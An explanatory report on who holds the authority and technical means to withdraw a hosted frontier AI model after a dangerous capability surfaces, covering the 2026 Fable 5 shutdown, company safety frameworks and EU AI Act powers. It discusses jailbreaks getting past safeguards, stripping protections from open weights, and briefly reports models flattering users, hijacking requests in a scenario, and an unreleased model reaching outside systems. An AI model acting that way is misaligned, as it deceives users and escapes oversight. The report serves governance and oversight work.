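# Who decides to withdraw a frontier AI model after it shows dangerous capability, and how fast

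## How a hosted model is switched off, and who is able to do it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers test these models for dangerous abilities before release, but the tests miss some. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on how AI companies might respond to emergencies, gives two reasons. Some dangers appear only once a model is exposed to real users, attackers and other software. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, for instance by connecting it to new tools. When a developer or a government discovers that a model can do something more dangerous than they had assumed (a capability surprise), someone must decide whether the model stays available. Withdrawal ends all access to the model. Restriction is any lesser step, such as blocking some users,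 uses or outputs.

Developers used to mostly make these decisions themselves. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American AI company Anthropic had released three days before. Export controls are rules on passing sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Both models went offline for every customer. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The order raised the question of who holds the decision right, which is the authority, recognised by law, contract or company rule, to order a restriction or withdrawal. The organisation that holds this right is often not the one able to cut off access to the model.

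### Hosted models and public weights

Anyone who has a copy of a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, can run the model without the developer. A hosted model's weights are kept on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users type into an app, or customers' software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and they receive only the model's answers. The company running the servers can end access by no longer responding to these requests.

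A developer has no comparable way to switch off a model once it has put the weights online for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there is no way to roll back all the existing copies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has rehosted or saved. The developer also cannot make anyone install a fix. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that nobody can centrally monitor such models, and that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their protections. O'Brien, Ee and Williams leave open models out of their emergency framework because they consider their proposed restrictions "largely unenforceable" for those models.

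Only a hosted model can be withdrawn, and the benefit may not last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap holds, then within months of a hosted model being withdrawn because of what it can do, an open-weight model that nobody can recall may be able to do the same thing. A developer could also lose control of a hosted model overnight if someone stole its weights, although as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a scenario in which the weights of one company's model leak and users employ that model to devise attacks on the filters of a rival's hosted model. The rival then has to withdraw its model because it cannot patch the holes fast enough.

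### Who can cut the connection

The developer has the most direct control, since it runs its own apps and its own API. Many customers instead reach the model through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft, where the developer may be unable to switch it off. For Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS staff own and operate. AWS has one such account per developer in each region, and the developers cannot access them, according to AWS's *Data protection*.

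Anthropic therefore had to ask AWS to revoke access. Two services that track outages preserved the notices from the night of the June shutdown. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records Anthropic's own status notice at 00:50 UTC on 13 June, which was still the evening of 12 June in Washington. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) shows that AWS posted at 01:26 UTC that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. The notices were 36 minutes apart, but the actual cut-offs may have come earlier or later. Two companies had to act, and a third or fourth also had to wherever someone had built a product on top of the hosted models.

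GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across all Copilot products the same day. Copilot is its coding assistant, which lets programmers choose among models from several developers. GitHub's business customers also had some control, because Fable 5 was off by default and nobody in an organisation could use it until an administrator turned it on.

A government can switch off a hosted model only by ordering the company that runs it to act, so the result depends partly on what the company is technically able to do. The June order covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, and American citizens could have kept their access. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Because the order took effect at once, Anthropic cut off everyone. If it had been able to sort users by citizenship, a large part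 of the service would have kept running.

In one known setting, a developer says it cannot cut off access to its models, although the weights are private. In April 2026, Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic told the judges that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Newsday specified that the filing concerned classified military networks. Anthropic had a reason to stress how little control it had, because the government's label implied that it might sabotage military systems. If the claim is right, though, only the customer could decide to switch off a model on such a network after it was found to be dangerous, and only the customer could carry that out.

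Within a company, the authority to shut down a model can be held at very different levels. O'Brien and colleagues urge developers to write down who may order what, but decline to recommend how to divide the authority. They do cite the cord above Toyota's production line, which any worker may pull to stop the line. In another of their scenarios, a model begins hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night while the chief executive is asleep, and the shift leader shuts it down because the company's emergency plan allows it. Without such a plan, the shift could have stopped the model but would have had no clear authority to do so.

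### What customers notice

To customers, a withdrawal mostly looks like a fault. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident ticket from another platform for programmers, reports that everyone who picked Fable 5 in GitLab's chat tool got an error, and that error rates across the related services stayed high. Users could select another model by hand. GitLab's engineers ended the errors by removing Fable 5 from the product. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), an article on a small trade site, reports that elsewhere, running sessions failed, while new requests quietly went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Whether customers got an error or a fallback model seems to have depended on how each product was built.

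A restriction can be harder to notice than a shutdown. When Fable 5's protections block a request on Bedrock, AWS's documentation describes the result as a standard successful response, with a label that marks it as a refusal and gives the category. A program that checks only for errors will treat the refusal as an answer.

Abruptly shutting down a model can cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a shutdown is more likely than a narrower measure to break customers' applications, which in some industries could cause serious economic loss or deaths. They want developers and customers to agree on fallbacks in advance: an older model, ordinary software, or a human operator. A developer can also keep a list of safety-critical customers, such as an emergency service, who retain access when everyone else loses it. However, attackers who break into those customers' accounts could still reach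 the dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that fallbacks may encourage people to use AI in places where it would be wiser to limit its role from the start.

A developer that has promised customers a minimum level of availability also has a financial reason to bring a model back early, so the paper recommends writing emergency exceptions into those contracts.

### Capability, bypass and harm

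A hosted model's safeguards are the measures that stop it from helping users with dangerous tasks. Anthropic trains Fable 5 to decline certain requests, limits who gets access, and reviews past use for signs of abuse. It also runs safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Classifiers can block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Anthropic set those for Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

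A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Universal jailbreaks are much more worrying because an attacker can reuse them for many tasks.

With these terms it is possible to keep apart three findings that public argument tends to run together:

- *The model has a dangerous capability.* Testers establish this by measuring what it can do with its safeguards reduced or removed.
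- *Someone can bypass the safeguards.* One working jailbreak is enough to prove it, even if everything it unlocks is trivial.
- *The model has caused harm.* This takes evidence from outside the laboratory, such as a victim, an attack that investigators can trace, or records of what users asked for.

Any of the three can be true without the others. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic had made this capability finding before release, but considered Fable 5 fit for the general public because of its stronger safeguards. The June order followed a report that someone had got past them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen turned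 up only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak leading to a harmful result. It therefore conceded a bypass but denied that the bypass gave access to any special capability or had done harm. The distinction is sound, although Anthropic was defending its own product.

How serious a capability is also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when the example assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model did the same today, an attacker would gain nothing, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

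In practice, it is hard to choose which finding or event should trigger a restriction or withdrawal under a stated rule. Waiting for harm is hard to defend when the harm might be an epidemic. If Anthropic is right that narrow jailbreaks can get past every safeguard in the industry, acting on any bypass would leave few models online. O'Brien and colleagues sketch a trigger between these two, which is evidence that a user has designed a dangerous new pathogen with the model, or a harmless organism using the same skills. The developer would then call an emergency meeting. Until it had fixed the problem, it would keep the model running only for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous model.

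### Four intervals

The speed of a withdrawal should be measured in four stages, because a different group of people can cause the delay at each one. The first stage, from discovery to report, begins with the first solid evidence and ends when that evidence reaches whoever decides. The second, from report to decision, covers checking and deliberation. The third, from decision to loss of access, ends when the last channel to the model closes, including those run by cloud companies. The fourth, from loss of access to restoration, ends when the last channel reopens.

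In an invented example, a security researcher finds a prompt at 09:00 on a Monday that makes a hosted model write working attack code for a common brand of office router, which no other public model can do. She repeats the test, argues with her employer's lawyers about whom to tell, and sends her results to the developer at 15:00 on Tuesday. The developer's staff reproduce the results and search their records, but find no sign that anyone else has used the prompt. They have therefore confirmed a dangerous capability and a bypass, but know of no harm. The head of security, who has the authority to decide under company rules, would prefer to block only these requests, but training a new classifier will take days. At 21:00 she orders a withdrawal. The developer's own service closes at 21:20, and the last of its cloud partners follows at 23:30. After the new classifier passes its tests, the developer's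 service returns at 21:20 the following Monday, and the last cloud partner's returns at 23:30 that Wednesday.

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to report | Monday 09:00 | Tuesday 15:00 | 30 hours |
| Report to decision | Tuesday 15:00 | Tuesday 21:00 | 6 hours |
| Decision to loss of access | Tuesday 21:00 | Tuesday 23:30 | 2.5 hours |
| Loss of access to restoration | Tuesday 23:30 | Wednesday of the next week, 23:30 | 8 days |

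The model stayed available somewhere for 38.5 hours after the discovery. Closing every channel the moment the head of security gave her order would have shortened this by 2.5 hours. The researcher and the lawyers accounted for 30 hours, during which nobody with the power to act knew there was a decision to make. Customers who bought directly from the developer lost the model for six days, and those of the slowest cloud partner lost it for eight. Nearly all of this disruption came after the dangerous capability was no longer accessible.

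## 2016 to early 2026: developers decide for themselves

Until 2026, companies nearly always decided for themselves whether to withdraw an AI system they had released. A few withdrew systems within days, without any outside order.

### Early withdrawals

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Users soon got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. In November 2022 Meta put Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, online for three days. It wrote fluent text full of false claims and invented references. Meta closed only the public demonstration, and researchers could still get the weights. O'Brien and colleagues give the 16-hour and three-day figures.

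OpenAI's case involved far more people. On 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything they proposed. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers had sensed before the launch that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements and user trials looked good. By Sunday 27 April staff had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback ended about four days after the release.

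All three cases involved bad behaviour, and none of the systems proved capable of anything more dangerous than its developer had assumed. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond to an unexpected dangerous capability. The facts were also unusually easy to judge because anyone could read the offending messages, whereas checking a claim that a model can write new attack code takes specialists.

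Withdrawal also caused little disruption. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before many other products depended on them, and fear that companies will hesitate more once customers have built a model into many kinds of software. GPT-4o had hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI could return them to the previous version, so nobody lost the service. Going back would not have removed a dangerous capability that the previous version also had.

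### The first detailed plan

At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous AI models from the market. That September O'Brien and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, published the first detailed plan for a company that has to do this. They adapted it from a US government guide to handling computer security incidents. They wanted developers to have many measures to choose from, so that a company could act early and as a precaution, without having to shut a model down completely. The measures fall into five groups:

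- *Limits on users.* The developer blocks particular people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list.
- *Limits on volume.* The developer caps the number of requests, users or applications. This slows down a propaganda campaign, but does little against someone who needs a single answer.
- *Limits on capabilities or features.* The developer filters the model's answers, shortens the text it can take into account, or stops customers from training it further. It can also try to train a dangerous skill out of the model, although the usual method only steers the model away from certain answers and leaves the skill in place.
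- *Limits on uses.* The developer bans the model from high-stakes work such as driving cars, or stops it from browsing the web and operating other software.
- *Shutdown.* The developer takes the model off the market, cuts the power to the machines that run it, or destroys it. It can also promise not to bring the model back until independent reviewers agree.

One of the paper's invented cases shows why a company may need something milder than a shutdown. A developer raises its hourly limit on customer requests, which makes it practical for the first time to run programs that let the model work by itself for long periods. Journalists discover that political opponents of a small country's government are using such programs to destabilise it. Other copies, run by unknown people, are stealing American chip designs. The danger came from this change in the terms of service, as the model itself had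 not changed. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, and lifts it months later, after identifying the culprits.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a company prepare long before any emergency. It should work out how its model could contribute to a catastrophe, decide which findings would call for which measures, write down each person's duties, and rehearse the most likely emergencies. It should also make sure that cloud companies and other partners have matching procedures. One team should be responsible for all this, and they suggest a security operations centre, the kind of team that monitors a large company's computer systems day and night.

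Once the model is public, the company monitors it by repeating its capability tests, scanning requests and answers automatically, and collecting reports from users, outside researchers and the press. It then has to sort the alerts, which may come from real attacks, authorised tests or errors. Staff who see too many false alarms learn to ignore them. The paper therefore recommends a low bar for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high bar for shutdown.

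When an alert is confirmed as real and serious, the company enters the execution stage, in which it contains the problem and then removes the cause. If a user has designed a new pathogen with the model's help, staff can block the account in moments, but this does not stop a design that is already circulating. They can still restrict the model to prevent a repeat while they train it to refuse such requests. The training takes longer, and staff have to check that it has not created new faults. In the meantime, the company should warn government agencies and rival developers, whose models may have the same weakness.

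The last stage, recovery, includes deciding whether to switch the model back on. O'Brien and colleagues want a formal procedure for that decision, with tests that ideally involve outsiders. They ask for "an extremely high bar" where a model has proved capable of catastrophic failure, and say the model should stay off if the company cannot fix the fault reliably. They also want the company to investigate afterwards why its original tests missed the danger.

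### Triggers and decision-makers

The paper recommends that companies fix their triggers in advance, partly because some emergencies leave no time to deliberate. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen has to work without human approval, because the damage is done once the user reads them. Automatic rules cover only the dangers their designers foresaw, so staff also need the authority to act when something looks wrong but no threshold has been crossed.

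The scenario in which a model hijacks other users' requests at night combines both methods. Strange answers appear from 1 a.m. When more than 3 per cent of answers draw complaints, an automatic rule suspends the service for all but a few essential customers. The analysts take until 5 a.m. to establish that the requests have been tampered with, and the shift leader then shuts the model down completely. Until then, the essential customers keep receiving corrupted answers.

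O'Brien and colleagues list what a company has to settle when it assigns the right to decide on a withdrawal: when an analyst must involve the head of security, who takes over if the senior people cannot be reached, whether several people can each order a stop, and how binding the plan is. A company can write some measures into its software so that they happen regardless of what managers want, and a government can penalise a company that ignores its own plan.

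The paper's most useful comparison is with trials of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused trials after participants fell ill. When this happens, the doctor running the study informs the company, which informs the US regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can stop the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review its advice. AstraZeneca needed regulators in five countries to agree before it could continue one of its trials. Stopping a trial was therefore much easier than restarting one, which makes sense when the possible harm is grave and the evidence is still coming in. The board's power to stop a trial also means that a company cannot keep one going for commercial reasons alone. The paper concedes that the process can be cumbersome.

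O'Brien and colleagues leave open who settles a dispute about whether a capability is dangerous. The question doesn't arise in their scenarios because everyone agrees on the facts. Anthropic and the US government had such a dispute in June 2026.

### Why a company might leave a dangerous model online

When a developer withdraws a model, much of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were at risk, while the developer immediately loses revenue. Some customers move to competitors and may not return, and others may sue if their contracts promised them the service.

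Competition makes this worse. If a cautious company withdraws its model and a rival keeps a similar one online, the rival gains customers and the public may be no safer. The prospect that open-weight models will soon catch up favors a temporary withdrawal over none, since even a few months may be enough to fix the software flaws that a model could exploit. But a manager who wants to keep the model online can easily use that prospect as an excuse.

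O'Brien and colleagues expect the incentives to cause some harm before any emergency. A company may spend too little on the tools for restricting a model, or set its triggers so high that nothing is likely to reach them. Outsiders would find either choice hard to detect, because the company would still be following its plan. A company confident it can recall a model may also be tempted to release it sooner, and then rely on emergency measures for dangers it should have found in testing.

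The paper offers several remedies. Refunds and a substitute model would keep some customers from leaving. Legal liability for failing to withdraw a dangerous model promptly would make delay expensive. Developers could also form a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do, to share the losses of any member that has to withdraw a model, with rules to exclude companies that want coverage without taking precautions. The club could replace lost income, but not a company's lost lead over its competitors. Rivals could instead agree on how to respond to a shared danger, although O'Brien and colleagues note that any information they exchange must comply with antitrust law.

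Two leading developers have since changed their own rules to account for these competitive pressures. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Anthropic made a similar but broader change in February 2026.

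### What Anthropic's rules require

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) compared these commitments with established risk management methods and found gaps, including in monitoring after release and incident response. That September, companies also began to publish safety frameworks, which state what protections each capability requires and who decides. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve of these frameworks in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

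Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, was still a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

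Anthropic gave up that unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This reasoning follows O'Brien and colleagues' argument about competition, but they treated competition as a problem to overcome, while Anthropic treats it as a reason to promise less.

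At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board, hear of the decision afterwards. Both must approve it in advance only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

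The policy has no separate rule on who may withdraw a model that is already public. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployment, so they presumably may also withdraw a model, but no finding obliges them to. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, all its competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In any other case, it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment".

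In April 2026 Anthropic clarified on its policy updates page that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). This answers the worry that the new policy might discourage a pause, but it does not specify when the company will pause.

Outsiders have some influence but cannot stop a release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The Trust can ask for an external review of the report and must approve the reviewers, whom the company asks to publish their comments within 30 days. If employees report a breach of the policy and Anthropic confirms that it involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify the board.

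### What OpenAI and others require

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the next threshold, "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company can reopen an assessment when new data appears.

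The framework's first version, from December 2023, also provided a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. The advisory group would deal with the matter urgently, and its chair would coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity for the first time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had already reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had paused a large planned training run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test.

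OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and it comes closer to an emergency procedure. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how to judge an incident's severity and whom to notify inside the company. Alerts can come from automatic monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Response teams then investigate and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". The published framework does not name the person who can order a restriction, and its only deadlines for incident response are the legal ones for reporting to authorities.

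OpenAI also records why it considers the risks of each model acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning "may no longer hold". This is close to what O'Brien and colleagues meant by a trigger fixed in advance, but the planned response is much weaker than a withdrawal. For models covered by EU law, if OpenAI has good reason to think something has materially undermined its original justification, it reassesses the risks and updates its report on the model "as appropriate". The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, and outside experts may advise.

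Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, an internal governance body must accept this argument before the general release of any model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels. The company reviews the safety case after release and may strengthen the safeguards. If such a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not dealt with, it aims to inform the relevant government authorities. Google gives more thought than most developers to whom it should tell, but the safety case is mainly a condition for release.

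xAI's Risk Management Framework, published in August 2025, has the clearest provision for a shutdown. If there is an imminent threat of a catastrophic event, the company may alert law enforcement, cut off the users involved and, if leaving the system on would materially increase the likelihood of catastrophe, shut it down entirely until a narrower remedy is ready. These are only examples of what xAI might do, so the company keeps its discretion, but an employee who wanted to stop a model could point to a published test.

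### A danger found after release

Suppose that three days after a launch, an outside researcher shows Anthropic that its new model can help a small group make a biological weapon, and that the safeguards do not prevent this. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could withdraw the model within the hour, or leave it online while engineers worked on the safeguards. Anthropic has said that it will keep its protections against this threat at least as strong as they are now, so it would have to repair the safeguards, but the policy sets no deadline for the repair and does not require the model to go offline in the meantime.

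Anthropic would eventually have to explain its decision in a Risk Report, but the next one could be months away. These reports cover every public model, and must justify the risks and describe any noteworthy lapse in protection. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither condition covers a discovery about a model that is already public.

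In October 2024, Anthropic described a more practical procedure among safeguards it presented as non-binding plans. When staff learned of a new jailbreak, they would retrain the classifiers to catch it. If they could not do so immediately, they would change the model's instructions to reinforce its limits and pass difficult cases to human reviewers. This is a sensible response to a narrow jailbreak and spares ordinary customers a shutdown, but it does not cover what to do if the repair fails.

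At OpenAI, the same discovery would trigger the incident plan. The response team would already have a procedure for classifying the danger and alerting colleagues. The team, or whoever it reported to, would judge whether the model had to be taken offline.

OpenAI has shown that it can write much stricter rules for models that are still in the laboratory. It described its precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also halt a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. The automatic stop has a precise trigger and a fixed consequence, and needs no manager's approval. Such a rule is easier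 to adopt in research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time but customers don't notice.

Two months earlier, in September, OpenAI had also begun to address the delay between discovering safety problems and reporting them. When it disclosed six new safety incidents that month, it was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

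Early evidence of danger is often wrong, and a strict deadline for withdrawing a public model would let pranksters and competitors harm a company by raising false alarms. A company could instead set a deadline for the decision. For example, it could require a named executive to decide within a day whether the model stays online, and to send written reasons to the board. None of the published rules at Anthropic or OpenAI require this, although both companies set deadlines for paperwork. Anthropic asks for external comments on its Risk Reports within 30 days, and OpenAI publishes material changes to its governance framework within the same period.

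Companies have used their discretion most confidently before a release, when no customers are using the model yet. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the general public because of its hacking ability. The four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover known biological and chemical weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage human plans, and automated research, but not hacking. Both of OpenAI's frameworks include cybersecurity thresholds. So when the US government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June over a reported way round their safeguards, Anthropic's policy gave its executives the authority to respond, but it had no threshold for hacking and no procedure for a model already in use. Anthropic issued the current version of the policy a week after access returned, with five changes, mostly to the Risk Reports and none about withdrawal.

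## 2023 to 2026: what the law let governments do

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to require a developer to take a frontier model off the EU market. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but these mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Officials who learn of a danger through these reports may still have to rely on the developer to act. In June 2026 the US government instead used export-control law, which Congress did not write with AI models in mind.

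### How the Commission can stop a model

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act has rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must address risks that include chemical and biological incidents, loss of human control and hacking.

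Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes the product back from people who already have it. The difference is small for a hosted model, because users have no copy to return. The power covers only the EU market, so the developer could keep offering the model elsewhere.

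The Commission would normally build up to such a request in stages:

1. *Documents.* Under Article 91, it asks the developer for information, giving its purpose and a deadline.
2. *Evaluation.* Under Article 92, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may test the model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. An alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt an evaluation.
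3. *Access.* The Commission specifies what access it needs and by when. It may ask for everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the model weights, and may have the developer turn off its logging to keep the tests confidential.
4. *Dialogue.* The AI Office may discuss the problem with the developer before requesting any measure. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

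Few of these stages are compulsory before a withdrawal. Under Article 93, the Commission may request safety measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this would let the Commission request a withdrawal on weaker evidence than it needs to request safety measures. A court would probably expect an evaluation anyway, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

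In July 2026, the Commission adopted procedural rules that let it act faster (Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755). If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The rules set no minimum notice period. However, the Commission must first make a prima facie finding, based on evidence that looks sufficient at first sight, that the developer has infringed the Act. Unexpectedly finding a dangerous capability doesn't by itself prove an infringement, since a developer may have tested its model diligently and still missed the danger. The Commission could argue that the developer broke its duty to reduce systemic risk by leaving the model online once it knew. The developer could reply that its safeguards were adequate.

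Lawyers could also dispute the interim power itself. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules on evaluations and on procedural safeguards for fines, and an order to keep a model off the market arguably falls under neither. The Act's list of grounds for a fine includes ignoring an Article 93 request but does not mention interim orders.

### When enforcement began

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The Commission confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) that enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

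The EU did postpone other parts of the Act. Its rules for high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the EU was negotiating the postponement, explained that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The procedural rules and interim measures took effect on 10 August, according to the introduction to the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) on a website that reproduces the EU's AI legislation. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had gone offline on 12 June, seven weeks before the Commission could have ordered the withdrawal of any general-purpose model under the Act.

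Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million for ignoring a request to withdraw a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The threat of a fine may persuade a developer to comply at once, but the Commission could not impose one in the first three weeks of an emergency.

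The EU's AI Office also needs staff who can judge technical claims quickly. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code praised the office's employees but thought there were too few of them, and noted that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute as a model for recruitment. It had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although it had no regulation to enforce and Britain had no legal power comparable to the EU's.

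The EU has at least made it clearer which office is in charge. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments to the Act gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The same office therefore supervises both a developer's model and any chatbot the developer builds on it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The deadlines are in the Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives a developer two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights, and ten for a death. It allows 15 days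 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights.

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report. The initial report covers the harm, the known chain of events, the developer's response and its recommendations for the authorities. The root cause analysis can come later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

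All these deadlines depend on harm or an actual breach. The Code defines a "near miss" as a serious incident that could have happened but did not, and sets no deadline for reporting one on its own. If a developer discovers an unexpected capability that nobody has yet exploited, the incident rules do not require it to tell the AI Office. The discovery may still require the developer to reassess its safety framework. It must then give the office any updated version within five business days of formally approving it.

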